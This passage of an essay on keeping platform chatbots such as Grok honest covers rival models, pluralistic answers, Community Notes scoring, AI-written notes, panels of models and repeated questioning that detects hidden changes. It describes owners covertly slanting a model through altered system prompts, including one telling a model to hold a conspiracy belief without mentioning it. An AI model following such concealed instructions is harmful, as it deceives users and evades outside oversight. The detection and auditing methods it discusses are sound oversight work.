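A rival doesn't need many users to provide this protection. If 10,000 of a million users ask both models the same question, about 9,000 will see a contradiction, and one journalist among them may be enough to make it public. So a 1% share that hardly reduces shared mistakes can still make capture harder to hide. On WhatsApp, where answers are private, someone has to publish the comparison before other users can benefit.

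People may keep using a model even after a rival exposes its slant. In the basic income trial, users rated the slanted chatbot as more biased but used it just as much. The threat of losing customers may therefore restrain an owner less than the threat of bad publicity or an official investigation. Comparing models also works less well against a subtle slant, because their answers may not contradict each other.

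The protection depends on who controls the rivals' access to the platform. An owner who wants to slant a model's answers has an extra reason to remove anything that users could compare them with. Perplexity's bot operates on X only as long as X allows it, and Meta showed in January 2026 that a platform can remove its rivals in a day. A legal right of access is valuable even if few people use the rival assistants, because the owner no longer decides whether they stay.

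Separate ownership offers less protection against pressure from outside. A government that can threaten every developer can steer all their models, as China does through its rules. Planted stories can also reach several models if those models search the same websites. In those cases, a useful second opinion has to come from a model the government can't control, or from people who have evidence the models didn't find online.

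## Can a single default model be made plural and open to checking?

A platform with one built-in model can still have it present several views, let people or other models check its answers, and let outsiders monitor the model for changes. These remedies don't require users to switch to a rival, which few do, but most need the platform owner's agreement.

### Three kinds of plural answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can reflect disagreement. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular perspective when a user asks for it. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in some chosen population would.

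The three can give very different results on the same question. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights, and found six distinct views. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, about 5% held a mixed position, and the rest held one of four other views. Only about 60 people answered each question, so the 5% is about three people.

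An Overton-pluralistic model would set out all six views in one answer. A steerable model would argue for gun rights if a user asked how a supporter sees the issue, and against them if a user asked for the opposing view. If 100 people asked a distributional model, it would tell about 61 of them that the laws should be stricter, give five the mixed position and give the other 34 one of the remaining views. None of them would know that others had received different answers. This would suit a researcher simulating an opinion poll, but it is a strange way to treat someone who wants help with a question.

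All three can mislead when a question has a known answer. Suppose 30% of a town believes the council has voted to close every library, but the minutes show no such vote. An Overton-style answer could make the rumour look like one side of a real debate. A steerable model might argue for it on request, and a distributional model would confirm it to 30 of every 100 people who asked.

Sorensen and colleagues apply Overton pluralism to questions without a single correct answer and warn about false balance. But they count an answer as reasonable if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, so a falsehood could qualify if enough people believe it. They allow developers to add restrictions and suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each view has.

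Many disputed posts mix facts and opinions. If a post says that a gun law halved the number of murders and that every state should copy it, a model should check the murder figures as it would any other fact. It can then present several views on whether other states should copy the law.

Plural answers can therefore reduce a shared slant on matters of opinion, and they may lead some users to look up views they hadn't considered. They do little about shared factual errors. They also don't prevent capture, because the developer decides which views count as reasonable. This remedy is easy to adopt because only the developer has to agree to it, but the developer can also abandon it without telling anyone.

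### How well models present several views

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested eight models from early 2025 or earlier. Each of 1,208 Americans answered three of 60 questions in their own words, rated how well each model's answer represented their view, and voted on statements by other participants. Software grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if that group rated the model's answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

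On the gun question, a model that covered only the stricter-laws view and the mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33, although about two-thirds of participants held one of those views. Over all 60 questions, the average model scored 0.39. The score rose to 0.687 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. Someone who read all eight answers would find many more of the viewpoints than someone who read one.

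The test is demanding because an answer that covers six views has little room for each. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used a looser measure and reported a much higher average, 0.86. That measure counted only whether models mentioned the values on each side of a difficult medical decision, not whether people with those values felt that the answer represented them.

Ordinary training may already encourage answers that cover several views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that training a model to be helpful makes its answers vary less, largely because each answer is longer and combines material that the model would previously have spread over several answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and trains a single small model to present several perspectives at once.

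But *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once they knew a user's belief. This could be a particular problem on X, where people often call on Grok after taking a side in an argument.

Steering also has limits. Most of the models in *POW* (2025) would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for views that combine free markets with social liberalism. Users might also ask only for their own side, as most participants did when He and colleagues let them choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning checker.

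Overton pluralism seems the most useful of the three forms for a default answerer, but researchers have paid it the least attention. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, found 29 studies that specified both a form of pluralism and a real population to compare the model with, and only four of these dealt with the Overton form. Wu and Bodhwani also explain how a model can match a population's overall opinion while misrepresenting every group in it. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group support a policy, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right.

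### How Community Notes scores a note

X already relies on people with different views to decide which corrections appear under posts, and it could apply the same method to Grok's answers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how the scoring works. (Birdwatch was the original name of Community Notes.) The system records each helpful rating as 1 and each unhelpful rating as 0, then predicts every rating with the formula

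predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous a particular rater is. *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's slant, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms, and X uses it as the note's score.

The software calculates all of these numbers from the ratings using matrix factorization, which searches for the values that best reproduce the table of who rated which note and how. It needs no information about anyone's politics, because people who keep rating the same notes the same way get similar viewpoint numbers.

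Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 10 have a viewpoint of 1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.3. If we ignore some further adjustments, a note's score is the average of the two groups' shares of "helpful" ratings, minus 0.3.

| | Helpful share among the 90 | Helpful share among the ten | Helpful share overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.20 |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
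| Note C | 100% | 20% | 92% | 0.30 |

In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear publicly. Only Note B passes, although it has the lowest share of helpful ratings overall. The large group can't make a note pass alone, because the method attributes one-sided support to the note's slant. The real system also pulls scores towards zero, which makes it harder for notes with few ratings to pass.

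In one of Twitter's own tests, people who saw a chosen note with a misleading post were about 26% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw the post alone. In a separate experiment during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

### What the consensus rule leaves out

The score measures agreement across viewpoints, not accuracy, so Note C could be a correct statement that one side doesn't want to hear. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that ballot counting was rigged against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims. Both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none passed.

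The problem seems to have been widespread before the 2026 midterms. eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports on a study in which notes failed to flag the vast majority of false election claims, including some that Elon Musk had promoted.

Notes are also slow to appear and rare, even on popular posts. In Wack and Warren's sample, posts with a displayed note received 5.3% of all likes. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, links criticism of these delays to a new scoring method that X began testing in November 2025.

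Organised groups may be able to remove a note after it appears. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the channel caused this, but the journalists found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

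Applying the method to Grok's answers could catch some errors that Grok would otherwise repeat to everyone, and make it harder for an owner to steer answers unnoticed. X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, so outsiders can check how it reached a result. But X would have to agree, and enough volunteers would have to rate the answers. The volunteers probably couldn't cover private chats, and even on X they would have to concentrate on answers under popular posts.

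### When an AI system writes the notes

AI could help with the shortage of notes if people who disagree with each other accept what it writes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested this on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Their system searched the web and X, checked whether it had enough evidence, and wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Altogether, the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, who could see which notes came from AI.

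| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Share that X displayed | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Share that raters rejected as unhelpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average score from all raters | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The AI system could write about a post only after enough users had asked for a note, so people often wrote theirs first and those notes had longer to collect ratings. The last row of the table reduces this problem by counting only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. In those ratings, the AI notes scored slightly but significantly higher.

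The AI notes' advantage depended on the raters' politics. On a 100-point scale, neutral and left-leaning raters both rated AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters rated them only about one point higher. AI notes did best on subjects such as health, where good sources were easy to find, and had little or no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which have repeatedly misled Grok.

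Raters more often described the AI notes as neutral and well sourced. These ratings suggest that AI can write corrections that people with different views accept. They measure how helpful people found the notes, so they don't show that the notes were more accurate.

X has since become the main author of published notes. *Briefing*, a newsletter article by DiResta and two co-authors (2026), reports that six accounts run by X wrote 55% of the notes rated helpful in September 2026. In June, X's system drafted about 240,000 notes, of which about 3,600 earned that rating. Matching this output would be expensive for outside developers, partly because they have to pay for access to X's data.

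Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), the engineers at X who built the system, argue in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* that it adds to human notes without replacing human authority, because people still decide what appears. This is fair with regard to approval, since X can't publish a note that raters reject. But X can choose which posts its system writes about, and other note writers may not cover the posts it skips.

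The arrangement also makes Community Notes a less independent check on Grok. The same company now provides the default answers and most of the published corrections, and AI systems that can search the same posts write both. If a false report misleads both systems, human raters have to catch the error. Giving outside writers the same data access would help, but X would have to agree to that too.

### Panels of models

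A platform could also ask several models to check an answer before users see it. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a system that splits a news summary into separate claims and finds evidence for each. Models from different developers then rate how strongly the evidence contradicts each claim, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The system marks claims with high scores for revision.

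It uses the worst claim's score for the whole summary, because an average can hide a serious error. If nine claims score 0.1 and one seriously wrong claim scores 0.9, the average is only 0.18.

Disagreement between models can be a useful warning even when shared mistakes limit the value of voting. In the earlier example, two models are each wrong on 10% of claims and both wrong on 4.6%. If the platform gives a verdict only when they agree, it answers 89.2% of the claims and is wrong on about 5.2% of those answers, roughly half the error rate of either model alone. Users get no verdict on the other 10.8% of claims.

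*Theoria* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in a test where three automated checkers each decided whether to approve proposed answers to 185 exam problems.

| Rule for approving an answer | Answers approved | Approved answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All three checkers approve | 67 | 97.0% |
| At least two approve | 109 | 93.6% |
| At least one approves | 140 | 89.3% |

The best single checker approved 105 answers, and 93.3% of them were correct, so a majority vote barely improved on it. Requiring all three checkers to agree raised accuracy more, but it left almost two-thirds of the problems without an approved answer. The figures also rest on very few mistakes, with only two wrong answers among the 67 that all three approved. Exam problems have fixed answers, which questions about breaking news often don't have yet.

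Models can also argue with one another before a decision. *Debating Truth* (2025) found that debating models judged claims more accurately than other methods, by 2.6 to 5.8 percentage points when the system had to search for evidence. Debate may also help people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), both human and AI judges assessed factual claims more accurately after two models argued opposite sides than after one model advised them.

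But debate can remove the disagreement that makes a panel useful. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that disagreement almost disappeared after one round, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. An extra check corrected some mistakes before the debate but had no effect after it. A platform should therefore record each model's verdict before the models see one another's answers, and tell users when those verdicts differed.

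A panel of models offers some protection against capture if it includes models that the platform's owner doesn't control. Three copies of Grok, for example, would all follow xAI's instructions. Even with outside models, the owner could choose which models to include or ignore dissenting answers, unless a law or contract prevented it. The platform would also have to agree to run the panel and pay for several answers to each question, and rival developers would have to supply their models. A newspaper could avoid most of these obstacles by running its own panel on a sample of the default model's answers and publishing the disagreements.

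### Asking the same questions again

Outsiders can also test whether a model has changed by asking it the same questions at different times. But a model's answers vary even when nobody has altered it. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, use a statistical test to tell ordinary variation from a real change.

The tester asks a set of questions several times and saves the answers, then repeats this later. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages the lists for the old answers and for the new ones, and measures how similar the two averages are. Next, it mixes the old and new answers to each question and splits them at random into two groups, many times over. If fewer than 5% of these random splits produce averages at least as different as the real ones, the test reports a change.

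Suppose a tester asks one question about a library tax four times in May and four times in July. All the May answers favour the tax and all the July answers oppose it. There are 70 ways to assign four of the eight answers to each month, and only two separate the answers this cleanly, the observed one and its reverse. The probability of such a clear split by chance is 2/70, or about 2.9%, which is low enough to report a change. With three answers from each month, it would be 10%, so the tester couldn't rule out chance.

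Kröger and Barkett tried the method on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by adding religious or political instructions to some system prompts and leaving others unchanged. Across all experiments, the method detected 444 of 454 changes and gave false alarms in 5 of 196 unchanged cases. It worked even when the prompt told a model to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it, and when the questions were about politics in general.

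These results probably overstate how well the method would work against a careful owner. Most of the added instructions gave the model a whole religious or political outlook, which can affect many answers. The same questions could miss a narrower instruction, such as one about a single company. The method also needs a fair starting point, because if an owner slants the model before the first test, later answers are compared with slanted ones.

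The test can also report changes that don't matter. Even a spelling mistake in a system prompt can trigger it. A routine upgrade could too, as could new information if the model searches the web. Someone has to read the answers to see whether they have become more slanted, more accurate or just differently worded. Frequent testing also adds false alarms. A tester who checks 20 subjects every day at the 5% significance level should expect about one a day when nothing has changed.

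Repeated questioning mainly helps against capture. It won't reveal a mistake that stays the same, and it doesn't support other sources. Its main advantage is that a university, newspaper or regulator can do it without the owner's help, as long as they can still use the model. They should test the app that ordinary people use, because an owner could change the answers there without changing the ones developers receive.

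### What prompts, change logs and source labels add

If testers find that a model's behavior has changed, a published system prompt can explain why. xAI never published the altered prompt behind Grok's South Africa replies, so Kröger and Barkett had to write their own biased version of Grok 4's public prompt.

A dated log of changes to the prompt, the model and its search settings would be more useful than the current prompt alone. Testers could check whether each change in the answers coincides with an entry in the log. A sharp shift with no matching entry would give them good reason to ask the company for an explanation. But only the company can keep a complete log, and a dishonest owner could leave things out. A law could require a log and let auditors inspect the company's internal records, but that would need the government's agreement instead of the owner's.

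Source labels help readers check individual answers by showing, for example, that a verdict rests on one anonymous post or that five apparent confirmations come from the same news agency. Grok named or linked a source in fewer than a third of the answers that Wack and Warren examined, so X could provide sources more often without changing the model's verdicts. But labels don't show which sources a model ignored. A model instructed to avoid criticism of its owner could still give an answer with several genuine, reputable links.

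The label may also name an intermediary, not the original source. DiResta's note-writing bot often can't open state and local government websites because they block automated visitors, so it has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. Election officials could fix part of this without X's agreement by letting such tools read their public pages.
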